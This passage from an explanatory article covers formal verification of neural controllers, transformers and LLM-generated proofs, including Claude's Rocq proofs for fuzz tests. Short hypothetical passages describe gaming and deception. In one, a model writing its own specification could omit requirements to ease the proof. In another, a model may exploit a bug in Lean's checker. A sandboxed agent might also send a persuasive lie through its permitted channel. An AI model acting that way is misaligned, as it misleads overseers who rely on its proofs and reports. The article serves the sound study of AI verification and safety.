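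If V loses at least this fraction of its value at every step, it approaches 0, so the system approaches the target. In the example, V(x) = |x| satisfies the condition with κ = 0.3, because |0.7x| = 0.7|x|. After t steps, the distance to the target is 0.7ᵗ times what it was at the start.

An ordinary network verifier can check this condition. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the certificate is itself a small ReLU network. With κ = 0.2, a solver looks for an x between −1 and 1 with

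|1.2x + u| > 0.8|x|.

Splitting at x = 0 gives two cases, and both reduce to 0.7|x| > 0.8|x|, which is impossible.

A barrier certificate shows that the system never leaves a safe set, which is often all that safety requires. It does not show that the system approaches a target. In the example, let h(x) = 1 − |x|, which is at least 0 exactly when x is between −1 and 1. If h(x) ≥ 0, then h at the next state is 1 − 0.7|x|, which is also at least 0.

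Finding a certificate can be much harder than checking one. A failed check does not show that the controller is bad, because a counterexample to the one-step condition rules out only the certificate being checked, and another may still work. For example, consider a system with two state variables that moves from (x, y) to (y, x/2). Both variables halve every two steps, so the system approaches zero. But |x| + |y| is not a Lyapunov function for it, because the state (0, 1) moves to (1, 0) and the sum stays at 1. The function |x| + 1.4|y| is one, since it falls by at least 28% per step.

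### Checking a certificate over a region

In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain how to check certificates for more realistic systems. They combine the physics, the controller and the certificate into a single calculation, and α,β-CROWN computes bounds on the result. The physics may include sines and products of variables, because α,β-CROWN can bound these with linear functions, as it does a ReLU. Its branch-and-bound search then divides the region of states into smaller parts.

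The verifier's input region must be a box, which causes a difficulty. V may decrease everywhere in the box while some states near its edge still move out of it, and outside the box nothing is proved. Li and colleagues therefore restrict the claim to states where V is below some level ρ. For every x in the box, they check that

V(x) ≥ ρ, or V(next x) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and the next state is in the box.

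A state with V below ρ then stays in the box, and its V never rises, so it can never leave the smaller region where V is below ρ. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) uses bisection to find the largest ρ for which the proof succeeds, repeatedly halving the range that must contain it.

For a continuous-time system, V must fall at every moment rather than from step to step. This condition involves the slope of V, so the verifier has to cover the calculation of the slope as well. It must also show that the motion never points out of the box anywhere on the edge where V is at most ρ.

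Proofs are hardest close to the target, where V is almost 0 and can hardly fall. In the example with κ = 0.2, the margin is 0.1|x|, which is 0.0001 at x = 0.001. The 2024 paper adjusts α,β-CROWN to favour splits at the target. In the example, a split at x = 0 makes the bounds exact, while a split at any other point leaves a piece around zero where they are too loose. Another solution is to leave out a small region around the target. The proof then shows that the system reaches this region and stays there, but not that it settles at the target.

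LSNC-ReLU, the small but difficult benchmark from the 2026 competition, uses this second approach. Its six inputs describe the state of a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, and each query covers a ring of states between two levels of V.

The cersyve benchmark tests safety certificates for nine control tasks with two to six state variables. According to Ladner and colleagues, each network contains the physics, the controller and the certificate, and has about 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. The verifier must show for the whole state space that the certificate is consistent with the safety constraint and that the system cannot leave the set the certificate marks as safe. The 2026 competition used 12 such networks.

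Certificates cover all future time, but they require a proof over the whole region in which the system may operate, and the number of pieces into which that region is divided can grow very quickly with the number of state variables. A reachability proof starts from a much smaller set, so CORA and CROWN-Reach could handle a quadrotor with 12 state variables, though only for five seconds of flight. CROWN-Reach had to divide the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes. CORA took 33 seconds using polynomial zonotopes, which can have curved sides.

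### Learning the certificate and the controller together

A certificate can itself be a neural network, and developers can train it together with the controller. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes the usual procedure, called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis:

1. Train the networks on sampled states, with a loss that penalises violations of the certificate's conditions.
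2. Have a verifier search the entire region for a state that breaks a condition.
3. If it finds one, add that state to the training data and return to step 1. If it proves that none exists, stop.

Suppose the controller in the example computes −kx, the certificate is |x|, and training starts with k = 0.1. The next state is 1.1x, so a verifier could return x = 1, where |x| rises from 1 to 1.1. Training on this state increases k. Once k reaches 0.4, the next state is at most 0.8x for positive x, and the condition with κ = 0.2 holds everywhere. However, the loop of training and verification may never end, in which case the developers have no proof, but also no reason to think that none exists.

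Faster verifiers have made this approach more practical. In 2020, *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* trained a controller and a barrier network together and checked them with an interval-based SMT solver. It suggested trying other verification tools that might scale better as future work. The 2024 paper used α,β-CROWN instead, and credits the tool's fast bounds on GPUs with making its harder verification problem solvable. Reusing a verifier's clauses also helps, as in the spacecraft-docking experiment by Elsaleh and colleagues, because each round's query is similar to the last.

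The α,β-CROWN team used certified training for the controller and the Lyapunov function in LSNC-ReLU. α,β-CROWN's success on this benchmark is therefore evidence about networks trained to be easier to verify. A controller trained only for performance could be much harder to certify.

### What the proof assumes about the world

A closed-loop proof applies to a mathematical model of the system. In the small example's model, the distance grows by exactly 20% per step without control. If the real growth is 60%, the same controller gives a next state of 1.1x, so the system moves away from the target even though the proof about the model is correct.

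LSNC-ReLU has another gap of this kind. It avoids sines and cosines by replacing the quadrotor's equations with a small network trained to approximate them. A proof about this network applies to the equations only if someone bounds the approximation error, and to a real quadrotor only if the equations are also accurate.

Proofs can allow for limited errors. Let w be an outside disturbance, such as wind, and e the error in the sensor's reading. The controller then computes −0.5(x + e), and the next state is

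0.7x + w − 0.5e.

If x starts between −1 and 1, it stays there as long as |w| + 0.5|e| never exceeds 0.3. It is no longer guaranteed to settle at 0, since a steady wind of 0.2 would hold it at about 0.67. Uncertainty in the model uses up part of the 0.3. If the growth without control could be anywhere between 10% and 30%, the next state may be off by up to 0.1, which leaves 0.2 for wind and sensor errors. Li and colleagues give a general condition for bounded disturbances that a verifier can check by treating w as an extra input. The bound on w still has to come from measurements or engineering judgement.

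Runtime monitoring can relax some of these assumptions by checking them while the system runs. Zheng and colleagues recommend the Simplex architecture, in which a monitor watches a high-performance learned controller and switches to a simpler, verified controller when it detects danger. In the example, suppose the wind is at most 0.3 and the sensor is exact. The monitor calculates 1.2x + u for each correction u that the learned controller proposes. If the result is between −0.7 and 0.7, the wind cannot push the next state beyond 1, and the monitor allows the correction. Otherwise it uses −0.5x, which always passes the test. The system stays between −1 and 1 whatever the learned controller proposes, so that controller does not need to be verified.

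The monitor can also compare each new state with the prediction. A difference of more than 0.3 means that the wind is stronger than assumed or the model is wrong. This warning comes after the event, but often early enough for the system to recover. If x is 0.5 and a gust adds 0.5, the backup controller still brings the next state to 0.85, inside the safe range. From x = 1, the same gust pushes the state to 1.2, outside the range, so the warning comes too late. With monitoring, we no longer have to assume that the limits always hold, only that the system has enough room to recover when they fail. The proof for the backup controller still depends on a model of the physics.

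Sensor errors are the hardest to catch in this way, because the monitor usually relies on the same sensors as the controller. If the sensor in the example sticks at 0, the controller applies no correction and the monitor predicts another reading of 0. That prediction is correct, so everything appears normal while the real distance grows by 20% per step. Detecting the fault requires an independent sensor or other evidence about the true state. For cameras and other learned perception, Zheng and colleagues suggest statistical bounds on the error, which would make the guarantee for the whole system statistical too.

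## Language models and the software they write

Neural controllers with verified safety properties have at most about a thousand neurons, while large language models have billions of weights. People who talk about formally verifying a large language model may mean proving something about the model itself, for example that no prompt makes it reveal a password, or about something it has written, such as a program. If a model writes a sorting program and a proof that the program is correct, the proof covers only that program, and the model may still get the next one wrong.

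Researchers have proved only modest facts about language models and small related models. But in October 2026, Anthropic reported that its language model Claude had proved security properties of code from 123 software libraries.

### Classifying sentences

VNN-COMP includes a text benchmark, SafeNLP, with two sentence classifiers. One detects when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, and the other recognises medical questions. According to Kaulen and colleagues, each classifier takes 30 numbers as input and has 128 hidden neurons, and the benchmark contains 1,080 specifications.

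A separate, much larger language model converts a sentence into a vector called an embedding, and a further step compresses the embedding to the 30 numbers. Each specification describes a box in this 30-dimensional space, built around sentences and their variants, and requires the classifier to give every point in the box the same label.

The proof doesn't cover the larger model, or any new wording that moves a sentence's vector outside the box. Most points inside the box probably correspond to no sentence, which is the embedding gap again.

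### Why attention is hard to verify

Language models are transformers, networks that process text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. In an attention layer, every token gets three vectors, called a query, a key and a value. The layer multiplies one token's query by every token's key to get a score for each pair. If the scores for one token are s₁ to sₙ, a function called softmax turns them into positive weights that add up to 1:

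wⱼ = e^sⱼ / (e^s₁ + … + e^sₙ).

The output for that token is the weighted sum of the values, w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ.

A ReLU network multiplies variables only by fixed weights. Attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, once to compute the scores and again to compute the output. One case split makes a ReLU linear, but no number of splits makes a product linear. For x and y between −1 and 1, even the tightest convex relaxation of xy allows any value from −1 to 1 at x = y = 0, where the true product is 0. Halving both ranges gives four pieces and reduces the widest gap from 2 to 0.5. Halving them again gives 16 pieces and a widest gap of 0.125. Enough splits can prove a property that holds by some margin, even though the relaxation never becomes exact.

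An attention layer also computes a very large number of products. Comparing 1,000 tokens with one another using vectors of 64 numbers takes 64 million products for the scores alone.

The exponentials in softmax cause a different problem for solvers. Alfred Tarski showed that an algorithm can decide any formula built from sums and products of real numbers, although the known algorithms are far too slow for formulas of this size. His result does not cover formulas with exponentials. Macintyre and Wilkie proved in 1996 that an algorithm exists for these too if Schanuel's conjecture, a statement in number theory, is true.

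Abstract interpretation has trouble with softmax because the attention weights it produces depend on one another. Suppose two tokens have scores s₁ and s₂ between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic puts e^s₁ between 0.37 and 2.72 and the sum of the exponentials between 0.74 and 5.44. Dividing these ranges puts the first weight between 0.07 and 3.7, although no weight can exceed 1. Rewriting the weight as 1/(1 + e^(s₂ − s₁)) gives its exact range, 0.12 to 0.88. But if both tokens have the value 1, the output w₁ + w₂ is always 1, while bounding the two weights separately gives a range of 0.24 to 1.76.

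A verifier can add the missing equation, w₁ + w₂ = 1. But the scores and values also depend on the same inputs, so similar errors appear elsewhere in the layer and grow from layer to layer.

### From small transformers to language models

The vision transformers in VNN-COMP are image classifiers that the α,β-CROWN team deliberately made small. One has two layers and the other has three, whereas large language models have dozens. The team also replaced layer normalisation, a standard part of transformers, with batch normalisation. Layer normalisation divides a token's values by their standard deviation, which depends on the input. If the verifier's lower bound for the standard deviation is close to zero, its bounds on the result become very wide. Batch normalisation divides by a number that stays fixed after training, so it is linear.

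α,β-CROWN handles these networks with a method called GenBaB, which extends branch and bound from ReLUs to other nonlinear functions. Even with these simplifications, it left more than a third of the robustness queries unsolved in the competition that Ladner and colleagues reported.

Text generation makes the problem harder still. Tokens can't be changed slightly, as pixels can, but only replaced with other tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 tokens. The model also produces its answer one token at a time, adding each token to the input for the next pass. Verifying a property of a full answer may therefore involve analyzing hundreds of passes through the network, with a discrete choice of token after each one.

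If prompts can have any length, there may be no general method for verifying a transformer. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange proved in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) that no algorithm can decide, for every transformer encoder in a commonly studied theoretical class, whether some input produces a given output. The problem is decidable with the fixed-width numbers that real computers use, but in some settings it is NEXPTIME-hard, which makes it provably harder than any problem in NP. The verification problem for ReLU networks, by comparison, is in NP.

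The theorem rules out a general algorithm for transformers of this kind, but it does not show that a particular property of a particular model is unprovable. Real language models accept prompts only up to a maximum length, so a computer could in principle try them all.

### Proofs based on how a network works

A proof can be much shorter if it uses knowledge of how the network arrives at its answers. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of which algorithm a network's weights carry out, can provide this knowledge. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) uses it to prove lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers whose task was to find the largest of K numbers. The transformers had one attention layer and no other hidden layers.

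Four numbers from 0 to 63 give about 16.8 million possible inputs. Running the network on all of them gives its exact accuracy, but each additional number multiplies the work by 64. The networks solve the task by giving larger numbers more attention and then copying the number that receives the most. A proof can use this mechanism to group similar inputs, identify the worst case in each group, and count the group as correct only if the network gets that case right.

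*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method, in which a verifier program takes a network's weights and a proposed explanation of how they work, and computes a worst-case bound on the network's performance. The program must be sound even if the explanation is wrong, so a bad explanation leads to a loose bound or a slow proof, but never to a false guarantee. Gross and colleagues therefore suggest grading explanations by how tight the bound is.

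The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. An explanation may describe most of a weight matrix as a simple pattern and leave a remainder that looks like noise. Suppose 100 such remainders each shift a score by up to 0.01. If their signs are random, the total shift is typically around 0.1, but a worst-case proof has to allow for a total shift of 1. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work could settle for heuristic guarantees about typical cases instead of proofs.

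The task was a toy problem, and the transformers lacked layer normalisation and the fully connected layers that hold most of the weights in a typical language model. The proofs also revealed nothing qualitatively new about the networks. In a follow-up, Wu, Jaburi, Drori and Gross (2024) studied networks with one hidden layer that combine two rearrangements of five objects. Their proofs ran three times as fast as brute force and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. But there are only 14,400 possible inputs, so checking them all was already easy.

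### Honesty and harmlessness

Faster verifiers would not be enough to verify the most important properties of language models, because there are no agreed formulas for those properties. Honesty, for example, depends on whether a model's statements match its beliefs. A formula for honesty would have to identify those beliefs from the model's weights and activations, and no accepted definition does this. Checking statements against the facts would test accuracy instead, since an honest speaker can be mistaken. The formula would also have to account for context, because a false sentence that could be a lie in a medical consultation may be harmless in a short story.

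Harm depends even more on things outside the text. An explanation of how locks work may help a locksmith or a burglar, and the prompt may not reveal who is asking. *AutoAssumption* (2026), a paper on discovering algorithms for machine-learning systems, argues that the quality of a language model's answers similarly depends on statistics of the data that researchers do not fully understand, so they have to measure it with benchmarks.

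One could train a second language model to judge answers, then try to prove that no prompt leads to an answer the judge rejects. This again uses the idea of a specification network. The proof would be only as reliable as the judge, and it would have to cover two language models instead of one.

Statistical guarantees are more practical. PLDI's *Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems* (2026), a keynote abstract, says that new formal frameworks can certify properties such as secure code generation and the risk of catastrophic conversations, with stronger guarantees than benchmarks or red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). A simple statistical guarantee is that if 1,000 conversations drawn at random from a defined distribution contain no failures, the failure rate for that distribution is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. But a model that passes this test may still fail every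 time on one particular prompt, which matters because attackers don't choose prompts at random. Someone also has to decide what counts as a failure.

### Proving the software around the model

Some useful properties of a language-model system hold regardless of the model's weights. *AutoAssumption* gives the example of a decoder, the program that chooses tokens, which can provably sample from exactly the distribution the model specifies.

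Speculative decoding is a method with this property. A small, fast model with probabilities q proposes a token, and the large model, with probabilities p, accepts it or replaces it:

1. Accept the proposed token x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)).
2. If the token is rejected, choose a replacement with probability proportional to max(0, p(y) − q(y)) for each token y.

Suppose there are two tokens, A and B. The large model gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the small model gives each 0.5. The system always accepts A when the small model proposes it, which contributes 0.5 to A's probability. It accepts a proposed B with probability 0.6, which contributes 0.3 to B's. In the remaining 20% of cases it replaces B with A, so A has a total probability of 0.7 and B has 0.3, exactly as in the large model.

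In general, the probability of proposing and accepting x is min(p(x), q(x)), and the replacements add max(0, p(x) − q(x)), so the total is always p(x). The proof does not depend on either model's weights, and it does not show whether the answers are good.

Other projects aim to verify the software that runs language models. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, a project that plans to use AI to build such software with machine-checked guarantees. One concern is that a fault could expose one customer's data to another, since a single graphics processor may handle queries from several customers. Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* mentions a company that is formalising PTX, a low-level language for Nvidia's graphics processors, to prove that programs for these chips are correct. If such projects succeed, they could also narrow the implementation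 gap.

### Claude's proofs for 123 libraries

OSS-Fuzz, a Google service, tests open-source software by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. The tests are small programs that pass arbitrary bytes to some of a library's functions. Fuzzing finds many bugs but can cover only a tiny share of the possible inputs, because even 20 bytes can take about 10⁴⁸ different values.

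In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), the company and its partner Theorem report that Claude turned fuzz tests into proofs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved that 239 test programs, from 123 libraries, exit normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.

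The proofs cover compiled code for RISC-V processors. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, reports that the system automatically converted each fuzz test into a formal specification and that Claude then wrote a proof in Rocq, a proof assistant. The proofs total about 180 million lines. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or roughly 33 per instruction.

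For example, suppose a program reads a length n from its input and then copies n bytes, one at a time, into a 16-byte buffer. The prover must show that every copied byte lands inside the buffer. If i is the number of bytes copied so far, the loop guarantees that i < n before each copy, but nothing guarantees that n ≤ 16. The proof fails, which exposes a bug, since an input with n = 17 overflows the buffer. Once the programmer adds a check that n ≤ 16, each copy has i < n ≤ 16, and a proof by induction covers every iteration of the loop.

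Induction makes large inputs manageable. A bounded model checker would have to unroll a loop that may run 64 million times. A proof by induction avoids this, but it requires finding the right fact about each iteration, which used to take experts a great deal of time.

Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them, according to OpenNET. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

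The guarantees cover only the functions that each test calls, in the way the test calls them. They rule out crashes but not wrong answers, so a decompression program that always returned an empty file could pass. For the zlib code in the Linux kernel, Claude proved the stronger property that the code follows RFC 1950, the published description of the zlib format.

The proofs also rely on mathematical models of the RISC-V processor and the Linux environment. They do not cover the versions of the same libraries that run on most phones and personal computers, because those are compiled for other processors. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, nevertheless sees advantages in checking compiled code. Researchers do not have to trust the compiler, which matters because compilers have many bugs. They also need only one model of the machine instead of a model for every programming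 language.

### Untrusted proofs, trusted specifications

Rocq checks every step, so nobody has to read 180 million lines of proof or trust Claude. It also checked every step of the proofs that Murray developed with AI tools. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers proof writing one of the best uses of language models because the checker rejects any invalid argument the model makes up, and the model has to try again.

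The same approach works for mathematics. In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, a team of Claude agents wrote a complete proof of the theorem for Lean, another proof assistant, in a little under two weeks. The agents produced about six billion tokens. Lean checked the proof, which uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and a separate program confirmed that the statement matches the one in Lean's mathematical library.

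Both extra checks matter because a proof could rest on an added axiom that assumes the conclusion, or it could prove a slightly different theorem with the same name. The checker could also have a bug. Keles mentions that when people discuss new Lean proofs, they now consider the possibility that a language model has exploited a bug in Lean's core.

Software specifications are harder to check than the statements of famous theorems, because there is usually no standard version to compare them with. For example, a specification for a sorting program might require only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a proof assistant will accept a proof that it does. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. A model that writes the program, the specification and the proof could leave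 out such a requirement, by mistake or because the proof is easier without it.

In Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, most of the human effort went into the statements and definitions, which people reviewed over dozens of rounds. A cryptographic protocol can require reviewers to audit a thousand lines of Lean, but they still found this much easier than checking every argument in the protocol's original paper by hand.

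It helps to take the specification from somewhere other than the model. Anthropic and Theorem used existing fuzz tests, so Claude did not choose what to prove. Another option is to prove that a new program does the same thing as an existing one. Fonseca describes how Aristotle, an AI agent from the company Harmonic, proved that a faster version of a C library for large numbers is equivalent to the original. The original code serves as the specification, including any bugs that remain in it.

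Keles wants people to stop using the phrase "formally verified software" and instead say which properties of a program they have proved. When experts verified software by hand, others could usually assume the properties were meaningful, because the work took so much effort and the experts' reputations depended on it. AI can now produce far more proofs than reviewers can examine.

### How much this helps AI safety

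Some researchers see formal proof as the basis for controlling very capable AI. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, proposed building artificial general intelligence that provably meets requirements people specify, and argued that no other path guarantees safety. They expected AI to make the proofs feasible. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed a framework that combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects on it are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the AI system against both. Clark Barrett, one of Reluplex's creators, contributed to the paper.

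The proof about the car in the crosswind has the same three parts on a tiny scale. The equations for the car and the wind are the world model, staying on the road is the specification, and Marabou and Agda do the verification. For a general-purpose AI, the world model would have to cover everything the system might affect.

*Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* questions whether such guarantees are realistic. It points out that the proposal goes far beyond the models that structural engineers use for bridges and buildings. Engineers understand how steel behaves under load, but nobody has a comparably reliable model of how millions of people would respond to an AI's advice. A proof that relies on a model of those responses could be valid and still be wrong about the world.

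Defenders of formal methods reply that software without a proof is likely to have weaknesses and that powerful AI systems will find them. This is a strong argument for verifying software that attackers can probe, but it is weaker for systems whose failures are not clearly defined, because a proof could cover the wrong property and leave the weakness in place.

Researchers agree more about using verification to secure the infrastructure around AI. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* stresses that a proof shows that a program meets its specification, not that the specification matches the world, and that a system can have many vulnerabilities even if one module is secure. It still supports using verification to help protect critical components such as SSH, the standard program for secure remote access. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks the formal verification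 of security properties ninth in importance, partly because AI agents may act in ways people cannot fully monitor.

A sandbox confines a program to certain files and network connections. "The agent can send data only through this channel" is a precise property of ordinary software, and a proof of it would hold however clever the agent is, as long as the hardware and the rest of the system behave as modelled. The proof would not stop the agent from sending a persuasive lie through the permitted channel. Claude's proofs make it much easier to guarantee the confinement, but they do not provide a specification that rules out such lies.

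In June 2026, the US standards institute NIST announced a proof that extends Kurt Gödel's reasoning to AI, and presented it as support for securing AI systems through continuous monitoring and updates (NIST, 2026). Gödel showed that some statements can be neither proved nor disproved from any consistent set of axioms that is strong enough for arithmetic and that a computer can list. Such limits apply to what one fixed set of rules can achieve in every case. They give a reason to doubt that anyone can permanently secure a general-purpose model, but they do not prevent proofs about particular programs, such as the 239 that Claude verified.
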